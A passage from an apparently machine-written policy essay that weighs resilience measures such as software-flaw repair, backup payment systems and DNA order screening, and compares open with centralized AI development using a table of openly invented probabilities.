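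Faster software repair meets these conditions fairly well. The June executive order told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where AI companies and infrastructure operators voluntarily work together to find and fix software flaws, according to National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk*. The Super Intelligence Force also formed a committee on protecting critical infrastructure, as Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race* reports. But a central list of unfixed flaws would be as attractive to thieves as the NSA's hacking tools were. The clearinghouse would be safer if it kept each flaw on record only until the repair was ready and never shared flaws with agencies that wanted to exploit them.

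Resilience also means depending less on any one company. In 2024 a criminal attack on Change Healthcare, an American medical billing company, disrupted payments and care nationwide and affected about 193 million people, according to The Progressive's *The AI Race is Putting Patients at Risk* (2026). A tested backup for payments would have reduced the damage whether the criminals had used an open model, a closed one or none. But hospitals would have to pay for backups they might never need, and many are short of money.

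DNA screening protects against biological attacks at a step that advice from an AI model can't replace. Someone who wants to build a virus from its genetic sequence usually has to order the DNA. Companies that screen orders compare each one with the sequences of dangerous pathogens and check who the customer is. The White House's AI Action Plan called for stronger screening, and The Progressive's article supports it.

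The evidence on screening DNA orders is mixed. MIT researchers reported in 2024 that 36 of 38 companies had filled their orders for disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft found that AI tools could redesign toxins so that screening software missed many of them. After its makers updated it, the software caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. Screening can therefore improve quickly when someone tests it, but it does little good while customers can choose a company that doesn't screen. Requiring every seller to screen would take them time and lose them some harmless orders, but it would give the government no power over AI developers.

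The earlier worked example, which uses invented figures, illustrates why resilience matters when choosing between openness and centralization. The table compares resilience with limits on emergency powers.

| Change to the example | Openness | Centralization without a leak | Centralization after a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.8% | 11.4% | 24% |
| A disaster leads to control 20% of the time instead of 50% | 13.8% | 11.1% | 21% |
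| Every chance of disaster falls by half | 9.4% | 10.7% | 17% |
| Both | 7.9% | 10.6% | 15.5% |

With these numbers, cutting the chance of disaster by about 40% is enough to make openness a better policy than even a centralized project that never leaks. Limits on emergency powers also help openness more than centralization, but not enough to change the ranking. Nobody knows whether software repair and DNA screening could achieve that reduction. Software repairs are already under way and have measurable results, but a 40% reduction would probably be harder to reach in biology, where vaccines take much longer than software updates.
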